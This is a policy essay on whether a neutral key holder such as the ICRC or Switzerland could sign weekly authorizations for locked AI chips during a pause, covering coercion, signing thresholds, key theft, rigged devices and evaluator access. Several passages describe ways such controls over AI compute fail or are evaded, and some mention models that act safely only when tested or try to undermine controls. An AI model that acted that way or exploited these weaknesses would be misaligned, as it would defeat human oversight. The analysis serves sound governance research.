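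The ICRC announced about 1,800 job cuts in 2023, when its income fell far short of its plans. In November 2025 it set a budget of 1.8 billion Swiss francs for 2026, 17 percent less than the year before, and announced another 2,900 job cuts, about 15 percent of its staff. The organization is clearly vulnerable to losing donor funding, but these cuts are not evidence of how it would respond to a threat, because governments were reducing foreign aid in general, not trying to change an ICRC decision.

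A signing office would be cheap by comparison. If it cost 20 million francs a year (an invented figure), that would be about 1 percent of the ICRC's budget, and the members of a key treaty could set up an endowment to cover it. The endowment would keep the office open if a donor turned hostile. But the donor could still threaten to cut its funding for the ICRC's other work, and the ICRC's president would have to weigh the decision to sign against funding for field hospitals.

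UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has survived a funding cut of this kind. When it admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, American laws from the 1990s obliged the United States to stop paying its share, about 22 percent of the budget. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programs, but it did not reverse the vote. The United States rejoined in 2023, partly because it worried about Chinese influence in its absence, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. UNESCO's choice was easier than a key holder's would be, because the vote was over and hard to undo. As a key holder, the ICRC could end a dispute with a donor within days by signing an authorization.

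### Pressure from Beijing and Moscow

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in its decisions, and Norwegian ministers told China so. China still punished Norway by suspending trade talks and political contacts, and Norwegian salmon lost most of its share of the Chinese market. When the Dalai Lama visited Oslo in 2014, government ministers declined to meet him. Relations returned to normal only in December 2016, when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

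The committee never took back the prize. Its legal independence protected the decision but did not shield Norway from Chinese pressure, and a key holder in Geneva with guaranteed independence from the Swiss government could put Switzerland in the same position. China needed six years to get the promise from Norway, so a soft pause of one or two years might be over before similar pressure worked. However, a government that lost most of its AI compute would push much harder than one embarrassed by a prize.

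The Soviet Union got faster results from Finland, which was then neutral and shared a long border with it. In August 1958 Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition that included politicians Moscow distrusted and left out the Communists, although they had just become the largest group in parliament. The Soviet ambassador went home, and Moscow suspended trade talks and withheld a loan. Fagerholm's government resigned that December, and Finland, though still neutral, had let Moscow decide who could govern it.

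Switzerland has no border with Russia or China, so it would be harder to intimidate. But the Finnish case shows that a great power could influence a key holder by having the minister who instructs it replaced.

### Pressure and the threshold

Requiring several signatures should make coercion harder, because a power that wants the chips to run must get several holders to sign. Suppose there are three holders, and in an emergency each has a 50 percent chance of giving in and signing when it should refuse. If they decide independently, a 3-of-3 scheme, which needs all three signatures, fails in 12.5 percent of emergencies (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If one of the holders gave in only 20 percent of the time, the figure would fall to 5 percent.

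The same holders do much worse under a 2-of-3 rule. At least two of the three wrongly sign in 50 percent of emergencies, and a sturdier neutral lowers this only to 35 percent. In 25 percent of emergencies, the other two both sign, so the neutral's refusal makes no difference. In another 50 percent, exactly one of them signs, and the neutral adds the second signature a fifth of the time, which accounts for the remaining 10 percentage points.

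A 2-of-3 scheme is far less prone to the opposite mistake, stopping the chips wrongly. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing to sign, because of a fire, a lost key or a misread notice, a 3-of-3 scheme stops the chips wrongly 5.9 percent of the time and a 2-of-3 scheme about 0.12 percent. If those are weekly chances, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 96 percent for 3-of-3 and about 6 percent for 2-of-3. To bring the yearly 3-of-3 figure below 5 percent, each holder would have to wrongly fail to sign in no more than about one week in 3,000.

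These figures all assume that the holders' failures are independent. That is reasonable for fires but wrong for coercion, because a great power that badly wants the chips running will press every holder whose signature it needs at around the same time.

Suppose instead that in half of all emergencies one power presses all three holders, and each signs wrongly 90 percent of the time. In the other half it leaves them alone, and each signs wrongly 10 percent of the time. Each holder still signs wrongly in half of all emergencies, but the holders now tend to fail in the same ones. The sturdier neutral signs wrongly 36 percent of the time under pressure and 4 percent of the time otherwise, which again averages 20 percent.

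| Chance that the chips wrongly keep running | 3-of-3, independent holders | 3-of-3, one power presses all | 2-of-3, independent holders | 2-of-3, one power presses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three holders average 50 percent | 12.5% | 36.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Two average 50 percent, the neutral 20 percent | 5% | 14.6% | 35% | 44.6% |

Common pressure makes a 3-of-3 scheme about three times as likely to fail, but a neutral key holder is still worth including. When a great power applies pressure, the neutral holder lowers the chance of failure from 73 percent to 29 percent. In a 2-of-3 scheme, it lowers the chance only from 97 percent to 87 percent, because the power can usually get both signatures it needs from the other two holders.

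The holders may also share a weakness that a great power could exploit without threatening them. If all three bought their signing equipment from one supplier, a power that secretly controlled the supplier could compromise them all, as American and German intelligence once compromised the customers of a Swiss encryption company.

A great power might also want to stop the locked chips from working, for instance because it owns many chips without locks. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, all three holders must sign, so it would need to coerce only the weakest one into refusing. This threshold is therefore the most vulnerable to pressure to refuse, even though it best resists pressure to sign.

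The figures in the table treat an emergency as a single decision, but the neutral would have to resist pressure for the whole pause. Suppose that, under 3-of-3, both other holders have given in and the neutral has a 1 percent chance of giving in each week. It would have a 59 percent chance of lasting a 52-week pause and a 35 percent chance of lasting 104 weeks.

### Small states that held out

Supporters of a neutral key holder can reply that small states defy great powers more often than these cases suggest. Switzerland itself defied the United States over the commodity trader Marc Rich. In 1983 an American judge fined Rich's Swiss company $50,000 a day for not handing over documents in a tax case. The Swiss government seized the documents to keep them in the country, citing its law against economic espionage, and later refused to extradite Rich. The United States never gained custody of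 him, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

Swiss law supported the government both times, but the United States was fining Marc Rich's trading company in 1983 and threatening UBS in 2009. Switzerland could tolerate harm to Rich's company more easily than harm to UBS.

New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships is closer to a key holder's refusal to sign, because New Zealand only had to withhold permission. A Labour government won the election of July 1984 after promising the ban. In February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in 1986. Parliament wrote the ban into law the next year, and the main opposition party, which had opposed it, accepted it in 1990 because voters liked it. Every government since has kept the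 ban. In 2016 an American warship visited for the first time in more than thirty years, under New Zealand's rules.

New Zealand could hold firm against the United States because the Americans chose not to impose trade sanctions and their navy had plenty of other ports. The same government gave way within about a year to France, which did use trade as leverage. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing a photographer, and a New Zealand court sentenced two of them to ten years in prison. France began obstructing New Zealand's exports and could have blocked its butter from the European market. In 1986, in a settlement brokered by the UN secretary-general, New Zealand handed over the two agents in return for an apology, $7 million and secure access for its butter. France was supposed to keep them on a Pacific atoll for three years but had brought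 both home by May 1988.

Lithuania did not back down under Chinese pressure, but it had help from larger allies. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", which Beijing took as a step toward recognizing Taiwan as a state. China blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports went to China, the EU took its case to the World Trade Organization, and the United States and Taiwan offered credit. Some of the trade with China later resumed, but by February 2026 a new prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, was calling the decision a mistake.

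A treaty that fixed the conditions for signing, approved by referendum, would give a Swiss key holder legal and public backing against outside pressure. Support from a rival power would depend on how many signatures were required. If the United States, China and Switzerland each held a key and any two could authorize compute, one of the two powers would always have a reason to protect Switzerland from the other. That power could replace export markets or credit that the other had cut off, but Switzerland would then depend on one side of the dispute it was supposed to settle.

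Under 3-of-3, whenever the neutral's refusal mattered, both rivals would be pressing it to sign, so it would need help from countries outside the race. The EU is the most obvious candidate because it is Switzerland's largest trading partner and could offset some of the lost trade. But European companies would also have lost most of their AI compute, so their governments might press Switzerland to sign too.

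## Do neutral bodies have the technical skill the task needs?

A key holder that never gave in to threats could still fail through incompetence. A spy might copy its secret key, or its staff might misread the evidence about an AI system and refuse to sign without good reason. The holder therefore needs skill in keeping and using a key securely, and enough knowledge of frontier AI to read the evidence correctly.

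A rule-bound holder mainly needs to be able to keep a key secure. Its staff must also check that a notice to stop is genuine, but governments can sign notices digitally, so this is the same kind of check that the chips make. Switzerland already has most of what this job requires, and the ICRC could probably build or hire it. Neither could decide on its own whether a frontier AI system had become too dangerous, because the AI companies hold the evidence.

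### Guarding a key and never missing a Monday

ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names, already does something close to the rule-bound job. It keeps the secret key that computers rely on to check that the answer to a web address lookup is genuine. The key is stored in safes at two sites in the United States, inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. Four times a year, ICANN's staff meet volunteers from several countries at one of the sites to sign the material for the coming quarter. At least three of the site's seven volunteers must be there to activate the module, and ICANN streams the meeting online.

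In February 2020 a signing ceremony was delayed a few days because a safe would not open. This did no harm, since the previous signatures were still valid. Weekly authorizations would leave much less time to recover from such a delay. The holder could sign several weeks' messages in advance and lock them away, but then a thief, or a government using force, could take the signed messages and use them without the key.

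Under a 3-of-3 threshold, each holder could miss only about one Monday in 3,000, or one every 58 years. No single office is that reliable. If any one site had a 2 percent chance of being out of action on a given Monday, keeping a full copy of the key at a second site would make missed Mondays much rarer, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the key. The holder would do better to split its own key among several sites using Shamir's method.

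| How the holder keeps its key | Misses a Monday about once in | Sites a thief must break into |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 50 weeks | 1 |
| Full copies at two sites | 2,500 weeks | 1 |
| Split among three sites, any two can sign | 840 weeks | 2 |
| Split among four sites, any two can sign | 32,000 weeks | 2 |

The four-site arrangement fails only when at least three sites are down at once, which happens in about 0.003 percent of weeks (4 × 0.02³ × 0.98 + 0.02⁴). These figures assume that the sites fail independently. A faulty software update installed at all four at once would make the arrangement fail.

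### The ICRC's hacked servers

The ICRC has already lost control of important secrets. On 9 November 2021, hackers broke into servers that held the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and their families. According to the ICRC (2022), they got in through a critical flaw in a login system that it had not patched in time. They then posed as legitimate users or administrators, so encryption did not protect the data. On 18 January 2022, seventy days after the break-in, the ICRC established what had happened. It first said the servers belonged to an outside contractor, then corrected its news release, *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), because they were its own.

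If those hackers had copied an authorization key on their first day, nobody would have known for ten weeks. The theft would have had no visible effect in that time because the chips were supposed to be running anyway. It would have become apparent only during a pause, when the ICRC refused to sign and the chips kept running. For that to happen, the thief would also have needed the other signatures.

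The ICRC can say in its defense that the attackers used tools found mainly among state-backed groups and wrote code specifically for its servers. It also points to an IBM estimate that organizations took 212 days on average to notice a breach. The stolen data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, so it had to be on a network that many people could reach. A signing device needs no network, because an officer can carry the weekly message to it by hand. The breach is therefore better evidence about how the ICRC ran a large computer system than about whether it could guard a few devices in vaults. But anyone trying to get an authorization key would be at least as capable as the 2021 hackers and would have years to try.

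### How the digital emblem works

The ICRC also has a project that uses digital signatures directly. It wants a digital emblem that would mark the computers of hospitals and relief organizations as protected under the laws of war. Pilots can recognize a protected hospital by the red cross on its roof, but a military hacker looking at an internet address has no equivalent sign.

A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, describes one design, called the Authentic Digital Emblem. A hospital generates a public key and a secret key, then asks an authority, such as its government, to endorse the public key by signing a statement that it belongs to a protected hospital. The hospital uses its secret key to sign the emblem, a short message that lists the addresses of its protected systems and the dates the message is valid, and publishes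 it where anyone can look it up. Before attacking an address, a military unit can fetch the emblem, check the hospital's signature, and check that an authority it trusts has endorsed the hospital's key. An arms depot could not protect itself by copying the emblem, because the signed message lists only the hospital's addresses.

The check also has to be secret. A soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without alerting the hospital. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, want the same to be true online, because attackers would not check for a marker if doing so gave them away. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) proposes a marker that a military unit could verify without even the marked computer detecting the check, and presents a prototype and computer-checked security proofs.

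The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged the project by consensus in 2024, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, and a group of large technology companies has pledged to back it. An IETF working group started in July 2025. A year later it was still settling what the emblem must do, in a draft by Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), *Digital Emblems*. The ICRC launched a second phase, meant to move the project toward practical use, in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

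The ICRC can attract good cryptographers and persuade governments and companies to take a technical design seriously. It has not yet run a signing service that anyone depends on, and it has deliberately avoided running one for the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati write that no international body will authorize individual uses of the emblem, just as none authorizes painting a red cross on a tent. Holding an authorization key would give the ICRC the kind of central role its own engineers have ruled out. A mistake would also do far more damage, because a missing signature under 3-of-3 would stop every covered chip, while a forged emblem might shield one military server for a while.

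### Swiss engineers and the defense department

Switzerland would find keeping the keys easier. Its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, have strong cryptography groups, and a Zurich company, Securosys, makes hardware security modules. The government has a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which collects reports of attacks, analyzes threats and helps the operators of critical systems such as power grids.

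But on 1 January 2024 the Centre moved from the finance department to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport, according to the NCSC. News.save.ch's *Cybersecurity* reported that the government transferred the Centre's staff and 13.7 million francs, and that it remains a civilian office. In *NCSC*, Switch, the foundation that runs the Swiss universities' computer network, complained that the government had praised the move's synergies without mentioning conflicts of interest, and warned that trust is easier to lose than to rebuild.

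Switch was worried about Swiss companies that share information with the Centre. The conflict would be more serious for a key holder, because Buterin wanted at least one signer without military ties, and the minister responsible for the Centre also runs the army and the intelligence service. Switzerland could give the key to another department or a new independent office, and limit the Centre to warning the key holder of attacks. This would be a sensible precaution, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government that distrusted the Swiss state as a whole.

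### Crypto AG

Foreign governments have a reason to be wary of Swiss encryption. From the 1950s, Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold its cipher machines to governments around the world. Its Swedish owner secretly cooperated with American intelligence, and in 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. It sold secure machines to some customers and weakened ones to others, whose messages the Americans and Germans could read. The Germans pulled out in 1993. The Americans kept the company until 2018, and journalists exposed the operation in February 2020.

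The company had come under suspicion much earlier. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months as a spy. After his release he talked to reporters, and the Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but never established who owned the company.

GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, found that the foreign intelligence service had known about Crypto AG's American and German owners since the autumn of 1993. The service nevertheless told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. It wanted to read the messages sent on Crypto AG's weakened machines itself, and it later obtained the technical details with American consent. The committee concluded that this was an intelligence partnership, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared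 responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew the secret at any time, and they kept it from successive defense ministers. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused even to accept a written note on the subject, and no defense minister learned of the affair until August 2019. The committee judged the cooperation lawful but said the ministers should have known. A Swiss foreign minister might therefore sincerely but wrongly assure Beijing that nobody had tampered with an authorization key.

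A rigged signing device could let its maker learn the holder's secret key without anyone noticing. The device generates the key from random numbers. If the maker has secretly limited it to a million possible keys instead of an astronomical number, the maker can try each one until it finds the match for the published public key. The maker can then sign in the holder's name, and the signatures will pass every check.

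The Swiss government itself bought insecure devices from a Swiss company other than Crypto AG. The company, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold them to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to two large firms. Its customers included UBS, around the time the United States was pressing Swiss banks over secrecy, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

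GPDel believed the Swiss government had escaped Crypto AG's weakened machines because its own experts could inspect what they bought and influence the design. It concluded that Switzerland needs independent cryptologists and suppliers that are demonstrably in Swiss hands. That is good advice for Switzerland, but a Chinese official who followed the same reasoning would trust only Chinese suppliers. A key holder could get around this problem by splitting its key among devices made in different countries. An intelligence agency that had rigged one maker's products would then get only one share, which is useless alone. American and Chinese engineers could also each examine every device before the holder generated its key.

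Swiss law would need to change too. The committee noted that the law still allows Swiss intelligence to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information abroad, and does not require it to treat all foreign states alike. China could reasonably demand a statute that bars the use of the key office and its suppliers in such operations before it accepted a Swiss key holder.

It is hard to say how much the affair has damaged Switzerland's reputation. Swissinfo found hardly any official reaction from other governments, and the states that had been spied on were especially quiet, since complaining would have meant admitting their own carelessness. According to The Washington Post, which helped break the story, China and the Soviet Union never bought Crypto AG's machines, because they correctly suspected the company of having Western ties. Its location in Switzerland did not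 reassure them at any point in the Cold War.

### When the mathematics fails

Guarding the secret key perfectly would not help if somebody could calculate it from the public key, which every covered chip contains. Anyone with the method could then sign authorizations, and the chips would keep running even if the key holder refused to sign. A large enough quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today in this way. The designers of a new lock would probably prefer a newer scheme such as ML-DSA, which the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2024. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

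On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by one of its internal AI models, according to the news site The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, but the fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A lock based on ML-DSA would therefore still be secure, but nobody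 can promise that it will stay secure for as long as the chips are in use.

The chips therefore need a way to change schemes after they leave the factory. If the key holder signs the update under the old scheme alone, anyone who can break that scheme can also forge an update. It would be safer to build two unrelated schemes into each chip and require a valid signature under both. If one breaks, the other still protects the lock and can authorize its replacement.

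Hash-based signatures would be a good partner for ML-DSA, because they involve no lattices. They depend only on hash functions, which scramble a message in a way nobody can reverse. Some versions can make only a fixed number of signatures per key, but this hardly matters to an office that signs once a week, since a key good for 1,024 signatures would last almost twenty years. Each signature uses one of the key's 1,024 parts. The staff would have to avoid using the same part for two different messages, since that could let a forger sign, so offices at several sites would need to keep a careful shared record of which parts they had used.

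The power to update the chips is also dangerous, because whoever can install a new public key can replace the key holder. A treaty should therefore require at least as many signatures for an update as for a normal week's authorization. Updates can also miss machines, and a chip that missed a change of authorization key would stop working. ICANN planned to replace its main key in October 2017 but put it off for a year after finding that many network operators' systems were not ready.

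The key holder would need staff cryptographers to follow all this, and ETH Zurich or EPFL could train them. But the lattice attack that The Record described came from an AI company's internal model. A neutral key holder might therefore depend on AI companies, which it could shut down, to warn it that its own cryptography was failing.

### Who could judge a frontier model?

A discretionary holder needs people who can tell whether an AI system has become too dangerous to continue. Switzerland has more of them than most countries its size. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built Apertus, a language model whose training data and code are public, on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the largest version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, and the team could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. The operation count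 is about two-thirds of 10²⁵, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

The Swiss team has been through every stage of building a large model, which would help it question a company's engineers. But when Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich said that the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). Weaker models may hardly show the behavior that would worry a key holder most, such as acting safely only when they detect a test, so experience with Apertus would only partly prepare the team for the task. The ICRC has experts on the law of autonomous weapons but has never trained or tested a frontier model.

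A pause would also take away some of the assessors' tools. If CSCS replaced Alps with a machine built from locked chips, the pause would stop that machine too, and Swiss researchers couldn't use it to test whether it was safe to resume. For those tests they would need a stock of unlocked chips, which would be awkward for a key holder to own.

Even the best experts can judge only what companies let them see. In autumn 2026 two leading American companies let outsiders see more than before. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

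METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and did. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to read it.

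A key holder with that kind of access could learn a great deal but prove very little to those whose chips had stopped. The ICRC would have the same problem if it were bound by its own confidentiality.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, describes agreements with METR and three other groups, each of which works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and it may publicly explain the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026),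 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that they did not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A discretionary key holder would need far more. In a period as long as Transluce's six weeks, it would have to make decisions every Monday about every frontier laboratory in the world. These arrangements cover only two American companies, which agreed to them voluntarily. A holder with access to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to their Chinese competitors would know much more about American dangers than Chinese ones, and Washington would object to any refusal on that basis.

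The holder could not easily force a company to open its files, either. It might threaten not to sign until the company cooperated, but withholding a device-independent signature would stop chips everywhere, so the company could guess that the holder would never do it over a missing document. Governments would have to compel access by law, with fines or license conditions that apply only to that company.

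### What Spiez Laboratory can and cannot teach

Rivals do accept Swiss technical findings in another field. Spiez Laboratory analyzes samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban. To earn and keep this role, laboratories must do well in regular tests of their analysis, sample handling and reporting, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. They need three A grades, or two As and a B, in their last three tests. In March 2026, the list for environmental samples had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including four laboratories that were suspended, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Spiez had top grades in all three of its tests since 2023.

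Neutrality has little to do with this. The list also includes American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories, several of which belong to armed forces. Spiez itself is part of the Swiss defense ministry, as Swissinfo's *Spiez Laboratory aces chemical weapons test* notes. Governments can rely on the network because every laboratory takes the same tests and the OPCW does not reveal which laboratories handled which samples.

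The system worked after the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, when UN investigators turned to the OPCW's laboratories. In *Support for the UNSGM* (2026), Spiez Laboratory credits strict quality controls for governments' unreserved acceptance of the results, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Russia still disputed who had fired the rockets, but the investigators only had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, which the laboratories could determine.

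The work has made Spiez a target. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW and found that they planned to go to Spiez next. The same month the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly cited what he called the laboratory's confidential results on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The OPCW replied that he had misrepresented a control sample. Spiez could say little in its own defense because its findings were confidential.

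An AI treaty could copy the system of tested laboratories. Organizers would plant a known flaw in a model, send the model to laboratories in many countries, and certify those that found the flaw. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it prompts failed. In an emergency, a treaty could require a neutral holder to stop signing once enough certified laboratories had reported the same danger, so the holder would only have to follow a rule.

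Chemists agree on what counts as finding sarin. Spiez Laboratory warns that biology has no comparable quality controls, so governments could more easily reject a finding that someone had used a biological weapon. AI evaluation is in a worse state than biology. Evaluators can check whether they found a flaw that somebody planted, but they have no reference sample for a model that is about to escape human control. METR and Anthropic could not settle how to interpret the evidence even while working in the same building.

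## Would the United States and China accept a neutral key holder, and on what terms?

The United States and China would probably accept a neutral key holder only if it could not stop their chips for long on its own authority. In the most detailed plans for a slowdown, the two countries inspect each other and there is no neutral key holder. In one of these plans, each country can also switch off the other's data centers.

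### What the main plans give to third countries

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, each country would send auditors into the other's data centers, and they could track down about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

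Under Plan A, each country holds something very like an authorization key to its rival's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, explains that the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and American chips run only while China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China puts its data centers in Canada and depends on American messages in the same way. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centers.

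*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a plan to build facilities abroad, in Mongolia and Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. These locations were chosen because the rival can easily reach them. Nobody needs to consider either country neutral, and Canada belongs to NATO. The plan has no single global regulator, and its proponents give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

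*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first two members, and both must agree to every new decision. The Council appoints and can recall the head of a technical body, and either member can veto that body's decisions. The article on these bodies reserves no place for a neutral party, though the two governments could choose a technical head from a neutral country. The Council can also admit more members, but Scher and colleagues have in mind states with significant power or leverage over AI, and a neutral state such as Austria would hardly qualify.

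The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that Switzerland's Apertus model exceeded almost sevenfold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. If either inspector does not respond, the new run cannot start, but everything already running continues. A failure to respond would therefore disrupt much less than it would with a chip lock.

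*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with AI rules in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines verification hardware with a "mutually verified" data center, which could run checks without exposing private data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses international inspectors who would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras. A neutral state could supply such inspectors or host the mutually verified data center, but neither role would give it the power to switch anything off.

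Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", that gives a neutral key holder even less of a role. Under it, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Each rival acts on its own intelligence, so the states don't have to agree on a key holder.

### The case for rivals checking each other

Governments tend to trust their own inspectors more than a third party's. If a Swiss team reported no violations at a Chinese data center, the United States would want to know how thoroughly the team had looked, and would probably consult its own intelligence agencies anyway. If the two countries inspected each other directly, fewer people would see military and commercial secrets, and small countries wouldn't have to resist pressure from large ones.

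During the Cold War, the superpowers usually verified their arms agreements themselves. They did so when Soviet missiles left Cuba, and Scher and colleagues point out that the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic nuclear weapons also left verification to the parties. One of those treaties, START I, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

International bodies have had some access to great powers' weapons. OPCW inspectors monitored the United States and Russia as they destroyed their declared chemical weapons, which the United States finished doing in 2023. But both countries had already decided to give up those weapons. The inspectors could report cheating, but they could not disable an American or Russian weapon still in service.

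### Why the rivals might still want a third party

Direct control becomes less attractive when it includes a kill switch. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, the critic imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and cutting everyone off to gain ground. China might worry that an unstable American president would destroy the chips for no good reason. A neutral key holder that could act only on agreed conditions would protect each side from unilateral action by the other.

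A rival might also fail to use its switch when it should. Forethought considers what China would do if it caught the United States cheating. China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and join the race. Mutual destruction would also leave China further behind. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Of the compute in protected storage, the United States has 80 percent and China has 8 percent. Destroying everything outside storage would therefore raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

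One possible fix in the same critique is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. A neutral key holder bound by rules would also take the decision away from the injured party, but much more gently. It would have little frontier computing of its own to lose, and it would only have to withhold its signature from a message.

Mutual switches also become awkward when a third power catches up. If Europe reached the frontier, Forethought expects that some of its data centers would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not then stop a European project without China's help, and China and Europe might cheat together. A device-independent signature avoids this problem regardless of how many countries have covered chips.

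Rivals also need a way to settle disputes before anyone resorts to a shutdown. In one episode of Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should provide a better way to settle such disputes. A member of Plan A's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even their loose arrangement would be better than none.

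Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that supposedly trustless verification still requires the parties to trust inspectors, standards of evidence and dispute-resolution bodies. Neutral officials could run a disputes procedure, much as they have hosted talks and carried messages. But Friedman also doubts that verification can give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change, and a neutral key holder could not provide that reason either.

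A neutral key holder also could not make the danger easier to detect. The same critic of Plan A notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but the equivalent warning for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

A weekly signature could also be too slow. Forethought worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and each tenfold increase would make such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks. Chips that had just received a signature could run for a week, half of that time, before a refusal took effect. A weekly lock therefore works better for a pause that starts early than for an emergency stop after compute has grown.

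### Military computing

The most serious objection to any foreign key holder is that no great power will let an outside body switch off its military computing. A shutdown would stop the Pentagon's covered chips along with everyone else's, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese commanders would have the same objection. Governments keep defense out of much milder agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Switzerland signed in March 2025.

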